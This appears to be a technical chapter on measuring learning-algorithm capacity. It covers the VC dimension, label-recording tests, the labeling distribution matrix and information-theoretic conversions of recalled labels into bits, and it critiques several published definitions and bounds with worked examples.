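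Finding the shortest program is impossible in general, but the length of the uncompressed list of a dataset's contents gives an upper limit on its complexity. Ramalingam and colleagues use this limit in a worked example of overfitting. Their datasets contain ten examples, each with five binary features and a binary label, so the list takes 60 bits. Their algorithm deterministically chooses one of 2^100 models. They assume all the models are equally likely before training, which gives a capacity of 100 bits, more than the 60 bits needed to list the dataset.

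The example is impossible. Datasets that fit in 60 bits can take at most 2^60 different values, and a deterministic algorithm produces one model for each, so at most 2^60 of the 2^100 models can ever appear. The mutual information between the data and the model cannot exceed the entropy of the data, which is at most 60 bits. The 2^100 models also cannot all classify differently. Five binary features allow only 32 different inputs and therefore only 2^32 different binary classifiers, so any model's answers carry at most 32 bits.

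An algorithm can meet the condition for overfitting only if some program shorter than the full list of labels can describe them. Suppose each dataset has 1,000 examples with 20 coin-flip features, and every label is A. An algorithm that keeps the whole dataset has a distributional capacity of 20,000 bits, all of it about the inputs. A very short program can output A every time, so the complexity is low and the algorithm overfits by a wide margin under this condition. But if it classifies by the nearest stored example, it makes no errors on the training set or on new data from the same source. The usual definition of overfitting compares these two error rates, so by that definition the algorithm does not overfit.

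The definition can also miss overfitting. Suppose now that the 1,000 inputs are the same in every dataset and that coin flips decide the labels. A lookup table stores all the labels, so its distributional capacity is 1,000 bits. A program that reproduces them also needs about 1,000 bits on average, and the description of the machine adds more. The table therefore does not overfit under the definition of Bashir and colleagues, even though it gets every training label right and half the new labels wrong.

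Both results arise because capacity counts information about inputs and labels together, while the program only has to produce labels for inputs it is given. Restricting capacity to label information would not fix the definition. A program that turns inputs into labels encodes the labels, so its average length cannot be much less than their entropy, and the label information in a model cannot exceed that entropy. Apart from a small difference due to how programs are encoded, the restricted capacity would therefore never exceed the complexity, and no algorithm would ever count as overfitting.

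### The bound from the VC dimension

Theorem 6 of the 2020 paper, which limits capacity to the logarithm of the hypothesis class's VC dimension, is false. A lookup table with one entry for each of 1,000 fixed inputs can produce every binary labeling of those inputs, so its VC dimension is 1,000, and the theorem would limit its capacity to log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. With coin-flip labels, it stores 1,000 bits. The linear classifier with ten weights is also a counterexample. Its VC dimension is 10, which would limit its capacity to about 3.3 bits, but it can fit any labels on ten inputs in general position, and ten coin-flip labels carry 10 bits.

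The proof wrongly equates the growth function, which is a number of labelings, with the VC dimension, which is a number of inputs. For the lookup table, the growth function is 2^1,000 and the VC dimension is 1,000. A VC dimension of v corresponds to 2^v labelings, so it is already on a logarithmic scale, and taking its logarithm again makes the limit far too small.

There appears to be no published correction. The version history of the paper by Bashir and colleagues ends on 6 November 2020, before the conference, and lists no erratum. Harvey Mudd College's *Publications*, which lists co-author George Montañez's work up to 2023, doesn't include one either. Sehra and colleagues mention the capacity bounds in 2021 without correcting them. Ramalingam and colleagues build on three other theorems from the paper, including the entropy decomposition, none of which the error affects.

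A correct bound follows from counting labelings, as long as it covers only the label information in the classifier's answers on the training inputs. The argument that limited a linear classifier with ten weights to 72 bits on 1,000 inputs works for any hypothesis class. On n known inputs, the answers take one of at most Π(n) values, where Π is the growth function, so

I(answers; Y | X) ≤ H(answers | X) ≤ log2 Π(n).

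For the lookup table this gives 1,000 bits, as it should. A more restricted class of classifiers labels 1,000 points on a line, assigning A to everything left of a threshold and B to everything right of it. The threshold can go in 1,001 places relative to the points, so the corrected limit is log2(1,001), or about 10 bits. The class has a VC dimension of 1, because it cannot label the left-hand point of a pair B and the right-hand one A. Theorem 6 would therefore give a capacity of log2(1) = 0 bits, which would mean that no such classifier could learn anything from data.

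The threshold classifier can reach this limit. If the labels come from a true threshold that is equally likely to be in any of the 1,001 places, an algorithm that always finds a perfect fit reproduces all 1,000 labels, and its answers carry the full 10 bits. The number of correct labels is a hundred times the number of bits because the position of the threshold determines every label.

The Sauer–Shelah bound turns the corrected limit into one that uses the VC dimension. For n ≥ v it implies that

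log2 Π(n) ≤ v log2(2.718 n / v).

With v = 10 and n = 1,000, this is about 81 bits. The limit is roughly proportional to the VC dimension and grows slowly with the size of the dataset. Other work on mutual information also uses the VC dimension itself instead of its logarithm. Russo and Zou (2015) derive such a bound in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* and note that the true figure can be much smaller when training selects some classifiers far more often than others. *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models* (2021) gives a bound in terms of the VC dimension and the number of examples.

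The corrected limit does not extend to I(G; D) as a whole. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, discuss thresholds on a line of unlimited length. For any algorithm that returns a threshold with the fewest possible training errors, no finite limit on I(G; D) holds for every data distribution. But if the distribution of the inputs is known in advance, for example from separate unlabelled data, every class of finite VC dimension has a learning algorithm whose model carries only a bounded amount of information about the training set.

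Even when the inputs are fixed, a model can contain more information about the labels than can be recovered from its answers on those inputs. A threshold between two neighbouring points can be any real number in the gap, so an algorithm could write all 1,000 labels into the later binary digits of that number without changing the model's answer on any training input. If the labels were coin flips, the model would then contain 1,000 bits of information about them, while its answers on the training inputs would contain at most 10.

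## Estimating capacity by experiment for any classifier

For many practical classifiers, nobody knows how to calculate the VC dimension or the growth function. *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011) lists support vector machines, multi-layer neural networks and random forests among the classifiers whose VC dimension is unknown. We can instead treat the learning algorithm as a black box, train it on artificial data and estimate its capacity from its predictions.

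### Flipping half the labels

*Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine* (Vapnik, Levin and LeCun, 1994) introduced the first such method. It measures how much a classifier's error rates can differ between two samples from the same source. If the hypothesis class has only one classifier, the two rates will be about the same. A very flexible class contains a classifier that gets everything right on one sample and everything wrong on the other.

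Searching for the largest difference looks harder than ordinary training, but a trick with the labels makes the two equivalent. For binary labels, the procedure is:

1. Generate 2n labelled examples and split them into halves, W and W′.
2. Flip every label in W′.
3. Train the classifier on all 2n examples together.
4. Restore the original labels and measure the error rate on each half.
5. Record the difference, repeat with fresh data and average the results.
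6. Do the same for several other values of n.

To see why this works, let e and e′ be the error rates on W and W′ with the original labels. During training the labels in W′ are the wrong way round, so the error rate on that half is 1 − e′. The training error on the merged set is therefore

(e + 1 − e′)/2 = 1/2 − (e′ − e)/2,

and making it as small as possible makes e′ − e as large as possible.

This is almost a test on random labels. Each example is equally likely to fall in either half, so its label is as likely to be flipped as not, even if the original labels follow a pattern. If the classifier gets a fraction A of the merged labels right, the difference in error rates is 2A − 1, the same correlation that defines Rademacher complexity. *Model Selection and Error Estimation* uses the largest difference between two halves of the training data directly as a penalty on flexible models.

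### Reading a VC dimension off a curve

Vapnik and colleagues went further and converted the differences into a VC dimension, h. They derived upper bounds on the expected difference and joined them into one formula. Write t for n/h. The curve equals 1 up to t = 0.5, and beyond that point it is

Φ(t) = 0.16 × (ln(2t) + 1)/(t − 0.14927) × [1 + √(1 + 1.2(t − 0.14927)/(ln(2t) + 1))].

The constants 0.16 and 1.2 were found numerically, and 0.14927 was chosen so that the curve starts at 1 when t = 0.5, where the merged set has h examples. Only h is unknown, so its estimate is the value that brings the curve closest to the measured differences.

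The table compares the curve with a calculation for least squares, a simple training method. It chooses a linear classifier's weights to minimise the squared difference between the weighted sum of the inputs and the label, which is +1 or −1. With many weights, random labels and Gaussian inputs, its training accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below √(h/(2n − h)).

| Examples in each half | Difference on the 1994 curve | Difference for least squares |
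|---|---|---|
| h/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| h | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 2h | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 5h | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 10h | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 20h | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The two columns are close, but the best linear classifier would do much better than either. By Cover's formula, h weights can fit 2h random labels perfectly half the time, and otherwise they can usually fit them with only a few errors. With h examples in each half, the largest difference should therefore be close to 1 instead of 0.72. On the curve, such a difference at that sample size corresponds to a VC dimension of nearly 2h. The constants seem to suit imperfect training, and a more thorough optimiser would raise the estimate without changing the hypothesis class.

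McDonald and colleagues report that the 1994 experiments recovered the known VC dimension of linear classifiers (p + 1 for p inputs and an offset), regardless of how the data were generated. If Vapnik and colleagues tuned the constants on similar classifiers, as the table suggests, this success is weak evidence that the method works for trees or neural networks.

The estimates also vary from one set of random samples to the next. The original design spread its measurements evenly over the sample sizes. Shao, Cherkassky and Li (2000), in *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design*, spaced the sizes unevenly and varied the number of repeats at each, and got more accurate estimates in simulations. Measurements with n below h/2 are clearly a waste of effort, because the curve is flat at 1 there and they show only that h is at least 2n.

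McDonald and colleagues tried to establish how many training runs are enough. For k sample sizes with m repeats at each, they bounded the probability that the estimate misses the true VC dimension by more than δ:

13 exp(−m k c δ² / 36,864).

Here c depends on how strongly the curve responds to h, and it cannot exceed 1/M², where M is the largest VC dimension under consideration. Even if we know that h is at most 20, the bound requires at least 82 million training runs to give 95% confidence that the estimate is within 1 of the true value. The proof also assumes that the average of the measured differences lies on the curve. If it doesn't, for example because the optimiser is better or worse than the constants imply, more runs will make the estimate converge to the wrong value.

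Accounts differ on whether the proof is sound. Mpoudeu (2017), in *Use Of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension in Model Selection*, reported that one of its steps does not follow, though a corrected version of the theorem is probably true. Mpoudeu and Clarke (2018), in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, credited the 2011 paper with establishing the result. Mpoudeu also questioned the derivation of the curve, which conditions on an event whose probability shrinks to zero, and found the 1994 algorithm unstable. Mpoudeu and Clarke suggest that this instability is the main reason few people adopted the method. Their version, for predicting numbers instead of classes, adds a second layer of resampling to steady the estimate.

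The fitted h is best described as an effective VC dimension, because it depends on the optimiser and the data as well as on the hypothesis class. Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik (1994), in *On the Effective VC Dimension*, pointed out that this idea assumes that real errors follow a formula of the same shape as the theoretical VC bound, even though the bound greatly overestimates them. They proposed a measure of capacity that depends explicitly on the algorithm and the data.

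### The labeling distribution matrix

In 2019, Sandoval Segura and colleagues instead looked at how much an algorithm's predictions change when its training labels change. They used the Iris dataset, which contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. They set some flowers aside, shuffled the labels, trained a classifier on the rest and recorded the probability it gave to each class for each flower they had set aside.

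Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a complete labeling. If a classifier gives species A a probability of 0.5 for each of five flowers, the labeling "all A" has a probability of 0.5^5, or about 0.03. Five flowers and three classes allow 3^5 = 243 labelings, so each training set produces a column of 243 probabilities that add up to 1. Repeating the process with K shuffled training sets gives K columns, which together form the labeling distribution matrix. The more flexible the algorithm, the more its columns should vary with the training labels.

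To get a single score, they treated the columns as random draws from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard kind of distribution over lists of probabilities. They fitted its parameters to the columns and calculated its entropy, expecting more flexible algorithms to have higher entropy. These are the averages over 20 runs:

| Algorithm | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | −1,128 |
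| 10-nearest-neighbour | −1,178 |
| Gaussian process | −1,244 |
| AdaBoost | −1,264 |
| Naive Bayes | −1,728 |
| Random forest | −3,100 |
| Decision tree | −4,908 |
| 5-nearest-neighbour | −8,429 |
| 1-nearest-neighbour | −17,227 |
| 3-nearest-neighbour | −18,175 |

1-nearest-neighbour scored far below 10-nearest-neighbour, and this ranking is badly wrong. With one neighbour, the prediction copies a single training label, so it changes whenever that label does, whereas with ten neighbours, changing one label usually makes little difference.

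The entropy of the Dirichlet distribution causes this by making the score higher for unconfident predictions. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, and it falls without limit as the distribution concentrates in a smaller region. The 1-nearest-neighbour method gives one labeling a probability of 1 and the other 242 a probability of 0, so its columns all lie at the corners of the space of possible columns. A distribution concentrated at the corners has very low entropy, even if every corner is equally likely. When ten neighbours split their votes 4, 3 and 3, all 243 labelings get some probability, so the column lies well inside the space, where the distribution has more room to spread out.

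The uniform distribution over all columns has the highest possible score. For 243 labelings, this score is −ln(242!), or about −1,090, so every algorithm's score is negative. Sandoval Segura and colleagues acknowledged that negative entropies are hard to interpret as capacities, and that they had no way to convert the entropies into bits of storage.

### Why K training sets give at most log2 K bits

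The entropy decomposition that Bashir and colleagues published in 2020 suggests a way to keep the matrix without the Dirichlet distribution. Let P1 to PK be the columns and P̄ their average. The plug-in estimate, which uses the K training sets in place of all possible ones, is

H(P̄) − [H(P1) + H(P2) + ... + H(PK)]/K.

The estimate ranks the nearest-neighbour methods correctly. For 1-nearest-neighbour, each column has zero entropy, so the estimate equals H(P̄). With enough training sets, it can reach log2(243), or 7.9 bits, if the five flowers have different nearest neighbours. For 10-nearest-neighbour, most of the spread is within each column, and the estimate levels off at about 0.8 bits.

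But the estimate cannot exceed log2 K bits for any algorithm. The formula gives the mutual information between a column, picked uniformly at random from the K columns, and a labeling drawn from that column. This information cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about which column was picked, which is log2 K bits.

With a thousand training sets, the estimate can therefore be at most 10 bits. To detect that a lookup table stores 100 random binary labels, an experimenter would need at least 2^100 training sets, or about 10^30. Even below this limit, the estimate tends to be too low, because the entropy of an average over a few columns is typically lower than the entropy of the average over all of them.

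### The label recorder

In the same 2019 paper, Sandoval Segura and colleagues introduced a simpler test that does not have this ceiling. A label recorder gives a set of inputs random labels, trains a classifier on them, runs it on the same inputs and counts the correct answers. The experimenter knows every label, so a single run provides evidence about all of them. They tested ten algorithms on the 150 Iris flowers, with fresh random labels in each of 1,000 trials, and published the following averages as estimated capacities:

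| Algorithm | Labels correct out of 150 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 149.34 | 149.31–149.37 |
| 1-nearest-neighbour | 149.34 | 149.31–149.37 |
| Random forest | 144.79 | 144.66–144.92 |
| 3-nearest-neighbour | 93.74 | 93.40–94.08 |
| AdaBoost | 92.58 | 92.24–92.91 |
| 5-nearest-neighbour | 82.85 | 82.50–83.19 |
| Gaussian process | 75.00 | 74.75–75.26 |
| 10-nearest-neighbour | 73.26 | 72.91–73.61 |
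| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 69.53 | 69.22–69.83 |
| Naive Bayes | 60.79 | 60.53–61.06 |

This time the nearest-neighbour methods are in the expected order. The figures still include lucky guesses, which isn't clear from the label "estimated capacity". With three classes, guessing alone gets about 50 of the 150 labels right, and naive Bayes got only 11 more than that.

The top two scores fall short of 150 because two of the flowers have identical measurements. Their random labels disagree two times out of three, and when they do, no classifier that sees only the measurements can get both right. The best possible average is therefore 150 − 2/3, or 149.33.

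### Scores on digits and synthetic data

Rong and colleagues extended the test to more algorithms and datasets. They trained each classifier on the 300 handwritten zeros and ones from the earlier nearest-neighbour example, with shuffled labels, and measured its accuracy on the same images. The label recording score is the average accuracy over 500 trials. They also generated synthetic datasets of random integer inputs and labels, with 2 to 12 features and 100 to 5,000 examples. They reported a separate set of scores on synthetic data for direct comparison with the digits.

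A decision tree sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no tests, and its depth is the largest number of tests an example can go through. A random forest takes a vote among many trees, and AdaBoost combines simple classifiers, giving more weight to examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. Naive Bayes and quadratic discriminant analysis fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine separate the classes with a flat boundary.

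| Algorithm | Score on shuffled digits | Score on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Decision tree, depth 1 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Random forest, depth 1 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 6-nearest-neighbour | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Decision tree, depth 6 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
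| AdaBoost | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree, depth 11 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Random forest, depth 6 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree, depth 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Guessing would score 0.50, so even a tree that applies a single test stores some information about the labels. Limiting the depth is a form of regularisation that greatly reduces how many labels a tree can memorise. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 end points for 300 images, so many images must share an end point and get the same answer. At depth 16 the trees recalled every label.

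The two linear methods show how much the training procedure matters. Both choose from the same set of flat boundaries, yet logistic regression scored 0.66 on the digits and the support vector machine 0.56. We can put these scores on the 1994 curve by treating the 300 images as two halves of 150. The differences, 2A − 1 for a score of A, are 0.32 and 0.12, which correspond to effective VC dimensions of about 36 and 6. The true VC dimension is the same for both methods, and could be as high as 65 for images with 64 pixels.

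The score for 6-nearest-neighbour follows from the same kind of vote count as for k = 21, except that ties are possible. Besides the image's own correct vote there are five random ones, which give 2^5 = 32 equally likely patterns. In 16 of these (1 + 5 + 10), at least three of the five agree with the image's label, and the vote is correct. In another 10, exactly two agree, and the vote is tied at three each. Breaking ties at random gets half of those right, so the expected score is

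(16 + 5)/32 = 21/32 ≈ 0.656.

The measured scores were 0.65 and 0.66.

### How the scores depend on the data

This calculation does not involve the size of the dataset, and Rong and colleagues found that the scores of nearest-neighbour methods stayed level as they added examples. The scores of most other methods fell towards 0.5. In these experiments, which used synthetic data with five features, AdaBoost's scores fell much like those of a lookup table with 100 entries, so Rong and colleagues suggested that AdaBoost's capacity is close to 100 examples. On the 300 digits, however, its score of 0.81 matches a table with 186 entries, so the figure of 100 is not a fixed property of AdaBoost.

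Adding features raised most scores. With only a few features, random inputs with different labels are more likely to coincide or lie close together, which makes them hard to separate. Deep trees scored highly with any number of features, and nearest-neighbour methods were again unaffected.

Most algorithms scored somewhat lower on the digits than on the synthetic data, which Rong and colleagues attribute to clustering. In the shuffled digits, the average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label was 16.6, compared with 39.4 in the synthetic data, so there is less room for a boundary between images with different labels.

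The two largest changes may have a cause besides clustering. Quadratic discriminant analysis scored 0.63 on the digits and 1.00 on the synthetic data, and naive Bayes scored 0.52 and 0.73. No other algorithm's scores differed by more than 0.12. Both methods estimate how much each feature varies within a class, and some pixels near the edge are blank in almost every digit image. Estimates based on features that hardly vary are unreliable, which probably lowered both methods' scores on the digits. A low label recording score can therefore reflect a poor match between the algorithm and the data, and the same algorithm may store far more labels on other data.

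### Random labels alongside real ones

A label recorder replaces the real labels, so it cannot track memorisation during ordinary training. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) give each training image a random label in addition to its real one. A small extra output layer learns to predict the random label from the network's internal representation of the image. Only this layer trains on the random labels, so they don't affect how the rest of the network learns its normal task.

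One experiment tested a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images, on the large photograph collection ImageNet. By the end of training, an extra layer attached to the network predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The layer failed when it was attached to an untrained network, so the result depends on what the network has learned. However, because the extra layer stores the random labels, the 70% measures how well the network's representation distinguishes individual images, not how many labels the network has stored.

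In a different network, three common regularisation methods all lowered the score: dropout (switching off random units during training), weight decay (penalising large parameters) and label smoothing (discouraging overconfident predictions). *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) reports that accuracy on the random labels kept rising after accuracy on the real training labels had approached 100%.

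Tests of this kind don't require a description of the hypothesis class, so they can also be applied to people. In *Human Rademacher Complexity* (2009), Zhu, Gibson and Rogers estimated the Rademacher complexity of human learners by measuring how well people could form concepts from randomly generated data.

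## Converting recalled labels into bits

Suppose a classifier trains on 1,000 random binary labels and then gets 750 of them right. We could report this as 750 labels, 500 labels or about 189 bits, depending on what we assume about lucky guesses and how the classifier stores labels. A fourth conversion also uses the probabilities the classifier assigns to each class, and can give a different result.

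### Correct answers and lucky guesses

The simplest conversion is the raw count, da, where d is the number of labels and a is the accuracy. Sandoval Segura and colleagues used it for their Iris scores. They argued that for binary labels the number of correct answers equals the capacity in bits plus a small number of lucky guesses. But the number of lucky guesses is small only if the classifier stores nearly all the labels. A classifier that stores nothing gets about 500 of 1,000 binary labels right, and one that stores 500 gets about 250 more right by luck. With more than two classes, the raw count has a further problem, because each label carries more than one bit.

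The guess-corrected count removes the luck. It is the number of labels that a rote memoriser would have to store to get the same score. Solving the memoriser's accuracy formula for k classes, a = 1/k + (1 − 1/k)m/d, for m gives

m = d(a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

For a = 0.75 and two classes, this is 500 labels. Multiplying by log2 k converts the count to bits. The formula assumes that the classifier either stores a label perfectly or guesses it at chance.

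With two classes, the guess-corrected fraction m/d equals 2a − 1, which is 0.5 here. The fraction is the average score when each right answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1, so it is also the estimate of Rademacher complexity that we get from a trained classifier. With k classes, m/d is still the average score if each wrong answer scores −1/(k − 1), which makes guessing average zero.

### The fewest bits that could give the same accuracy

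The information bound drops the assumption that labels are either stored perfectly or not at all. Someone who has the classifier's answer for one input and wants the true label must first find out whether the answer is right. That takes at most h(a) bits on average, where

h(a) = −a log2 a − (1 − a) log2(1 − a).

If the answer is wrong, which happens in a fraction 1 − a of cases, they must also find out which of the other k − 1 classes is correct, and that takes at most log2(k − 1) bits. Without the classifier they would have needed log2 k bits. The answers to all d inputs therefore carry at least

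d[log2 k − h(a) − (1 − a) log2(k − 1)]

bits about the labels. With two classes the last term is zero, which leaves d(1 − h(a)). For a = 0.75, h(a) is about 0.811, so the bound is about 189 bits.

The binary formula comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies compression with errors allowed. Krishnamachari (2026) derives it in a similar way in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) apply the k-class version to a model that memorises randomly assigned answers to questions. Answers computed from a memory of B bits cannot carry more than B bits of information about the labels, so B must be at least as large as the bound.

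Wang and colleagues also give a counting argument for the formula. For any labeling of 1,000 inputs, at most 2^811 labelings differ from it on 250 or fewer inputs. A list that includes a labeling within 250 errors of each of the 2^1,000 possible labelings must therefore have at least 2^189 entries, so specifying which entry to use takes at least 189 bits.

The table gives the three conversions for 1,000 binary labels:

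| Accuracy | Raw count | Guess-corrected count | Information bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 550 | 100 | 7 |
| 60% | 600 | 200 | 29 |
| 75% | 750 | 500 | 189 |
| 90% | 900 | 800 | 531 |
| 99% | 990 | 980 | 919 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The 919 bits at 99% accuracy match Shannon's example of a noisy line that corrupts one symbol in a hundred. When accuracy is near chance, the bound grows with the square of the margin over guessing, so raising the margin from 5 to 10 percentage points roughly quadruples the bits.

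The same accuracy corresponds to many more bits when there are more classes. A classifier that gets 60% of 1,000 ten-class labels right has a bound of about 1,083 bits, compared with 29 for binary labels. Bits are also useful for comparing memories whose stored items differ in size. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs of memory network by the mutual information between recalled and correct patterns. The modular design stored more patterns, but each contained less information, so the two designs stored similar amounts of information per weight.

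The bound assumes that the labels are uniform and independent, and that a is the expected accuracy. It is exact only when each answer is equally likely to be wrong, which is the least informative pattern of errors. A classifier could instead answer B for half of the examples labelled B, and A for everything else. It would still be right 75% of the time, but its B answers would always be correct and a third of its A answers would be wrong. These answers would carry about 311 bits per 1,000 labels, compared with the bound of 189.

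Applying the formula to a single run slightly overstates the information, because any departure from chance counts as information. Even guessing scores about 0.7 bits on average, whatever the number of labels. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the binary formula to one draw of the labels, but the overstatement matters little for a network that stores thousands of bits.

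### Why a lookup table needs 500 bits

A rote memoriser that reaches 75% accuracy on 1,000 random binary labels stores 500 of them at one bit each and guesses the other 500. Krishnamachari analyses the smallest version of this scheme, which keeps the first label of every pair and uses it as the answer for both. It stores 0.5 bits per label and gets 25% of labels wrong, and no other code that compresses pairs to one bit does better.

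Groups of three already allow a scheme that uses fewer bits. We store only the majority class of each group and use it as the answer for all three labels. A quarter of the time the three labels agree and there are no errors. Otherwise one of the three answers is wrong, so the accuracy is again 75%. The scheme uses one bit for every three labels, or about 333 bits for 1,000 labels, and no individual label can be recovered with certainty.

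Longer groups save more bits, because one bit can describe many labels at once. The limit is 0.189 bits per label. Krishnamachari explains that for fair coin flips the extra bits per label shrink quickly as the group grows, so a code for all 1,000 labels together should need only slightly more than 189 bits. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* compares the schemes at equal storage. When 100 random bits must fit into 50, keeping half and guessing the rest gives 25% errors, while an efficient code can reduce this to about 11%.

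The difference can be larger with more classes. Wang and colleagues calculate that 160 bits could allow about 35% accuracy on 500 ten-class labels, while a lookup table of the same size would hold 48 labels and reach about 19% accuracy.

Some classifiers resemble an efficient code more than a lookup table. Training searches the labelings in the hypothesis class for one close to the data. A linear classifier with ten weights, for example, can reach at most about 66% accuracy on 1,000 inputs. At that accuracy, the guess-corrected count is about 316 labels, while the information bound is about 73 bits, close to the 72 bits that the classifier's answers can carry.

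The 500-bit figure for the lookup table also leaves out the bits needed to record which examples it contains. Wang and colleagues give this number as the logarithm of the number of possible selections. There are about 2^995 ways to choose 500 examples from 1,000, so a table with an arbitrary selection would need about 1,495 bits in total, more than it takes to store all 1,000 labels. The table needs only 500 bits if a fixed rule determines the selection, such as keeping the first 500.

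The guess-corrected count can therefore be higher or lower than the number of bits stored. For the majority scheme, it gives 500 bits, although the scheme stores 333. For the 21-nearest-neighbour classifier on 300 shuffled digits, it gives about 54 bits and the information bound gives about 7, although the classifier keeps all the labels, which carry about 296 bits. Only the information bound is a valid lower limit in both cases, though it is very weak for the nearest-neighbour classifier.

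### Code length from predicted probabilities

Many classifiers give a probability for each class as well as an answer. Morris and colleagues use such probabilities to measure memorisation in language models, and the same method works for labels. Someone who has the classifier and the inputs can write down the labels with arithmetic coding, a compression method that uses about −log2 p bits for an outcome with predicted probability p. Let p1 to pd be the probabilities that the classifier gives to the correct labels. The classifier then saves

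d log2 k + log2 p1 + log2 p2 + ... + log2 pd

bits compared with writing the labels out in full.

Averaged over random labels, this saving cannot exceed the information the model holds about them, because no code can be shorter on average than the remaining uncertainty. The saving can be much lower, since another code might make better use of the model. Coding each label separately also misses information about combinations of labels. For example, a model that records only whether two labels match holds one bit about the pair but does not help to predict either label on its own. Morris and colleagues prove more generally that the total memorisation of independent items is at most the memorisation of the whole dataset.

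The result depends heavily on the probabilities. Here are three classifiers that all have 75% accuracy on 1,000 binary labels:

| Probabilities | Code length (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for 500 stored labels, 50% for each class on the rest | 500 | 500 |
| 75% for every answer it gives | 811 | 189 |
| 99% for every answer it gives | 1,672 | −672 |

The first is a rote memoriser whose probabilities show which labels it has stored. The second gives the same figure as the information bound, which we get by ignoring the classifier's own probabilities and trusting every answer equally. The third is badly overconfident, so each of its 250 mistakes takes 6.6 bits to correct. Its saving is negative because its probabilities make a poor code. Replacing them with 75% would recover the 189 bits, minus about 10 bits to record how many answers were right.

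For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues use either the trained model or a reference model, whichever gives the item a higher probability. A real code would also need to record which model it used, adding one bit per item. That is negligible for a 64-token passage but as large as a whole binary label. If we applied the rule to single labels, with a reference that gives each label a probability of 50%, a classifier that guessed at random with complete confidence would appear to save 500 bits on 1,000 labels. For random data, Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the trained model's probabilities.

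### The Iris scores in bits

We can convert the label recorder scores that Sandoval Segura and colleagues published for the 150 Iris flowers. There are three classes, so guessing gets 50 labels right on average, and all 150 labels together carry about 238 bits.

| Algorithm | Published capacity | Guess-corrected labels | The same in bits | Information bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, 1-nearest-neighbour | 149.34 | 149 | 236 | 231 |
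| Random forest | 144.79 | 142 | 225 | 200 |
| 3-nearest-neighbour | 93.74 | 66 | 104 | 38 |
| AdaBoost | 92.58 | 64 | 101 | 36 |
| 5-nearest-neighbour | 82.85 | 49 | 78 | 22 |
| Gaussian process | 75.00 | 38 | 59 | 13 |
| 10-nearest-neighbour | 73.26 | 35 | 55 | 11 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 69.53 | 29 | 46 | 7.9 |
| Naive Bayes | 60.79 | 16 | 26 | 2.4 |

Each label carries 1.58 bits. The published figure for naive Bayes, 60.79 correct answers, is much higher than the number of labels it stored. About 45 of those answers are lucky guesses, which leaves about 16 labels, or 26 bits. An efficient code could reach the same accuracy with about 2.4 bits. The random forest's published figure of 144.79 is close to its guess-corrected count of 142 labels, but it is too low as a number of bits, because 142 labels carry about 225 bits.

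The algorithms are in the same order in every column, because every conversion increases with accuracy when the dataset is fixed. But the gaps between algorithms depend heavily on the conversion. The random forest scores 2.4 times as high as naive Bayes on the published measure, about 9 times as high after guess correction and about 80 times as high on the information bound.

The information bound uses only the overall error rate, so it doesn't account for where the errors occur. The decision tree's errors are all on the two flowers with identical measurements. A tree that gives each of their two conflicting labels a probability of 50% would save about 236 bits, measured by code length, compared with the bound of 231.

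### What the confidence interval covers

Rong and colleagues give a confidence interval for the guess-corrected count. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1. The probability that this average differs from the expected accuracy by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2nε²).

In the paper's example, a rote memoriser averages 80% accuracy over 1,000 trials. For ε = 0.04 the formula gives about 0.08, so the expected accuracy is between 76% and 84% with at least 90% confidence. With 1,000 binary labels in each trial, that range corresponds to a table of 520 to 680 entries.

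The interval is far wider than necessary because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1, however much they vary. A memoriser that stores 600 of 1,000 labels guesses only the other 400, so its accuracy varies between trials with a standard deviation of one percentage point. An ordinary 95% interval from 1,000 trials would run from about 599 to 601 entries.

Neither interval covers the possibility that the conversion itself is wrong. For an arbitrary algorithm, Rong and colleagues write the number of memorised labels as

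m = d(a − u)/(1 − u),

where u is the accuracy on labels that the algorithm has not memorised. They conjecture that u is about 1/k on random data, because an algorithm has no pattern to generalise from. The estimate is sensitive to this value. If accuracy on 1,000 binary labels is 80%, then m is 600 for u = 0.5, 500 for u = 0.6 and 333 for u = 0.7. Running more trials gives a more precise value of a, but no information about u.

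Recalled labels are hard to convert into bits because a classifier can be influenced by a label without storing it outright. With 21 neighbours, for example, an image's own label is only one of 21 votes, and the expected accuracy is 58.8%. That score is consistent with memorising about 53 of the 300 labels and guessing the rest, but also with memorising none and having a 58.8% chance of being right on each.

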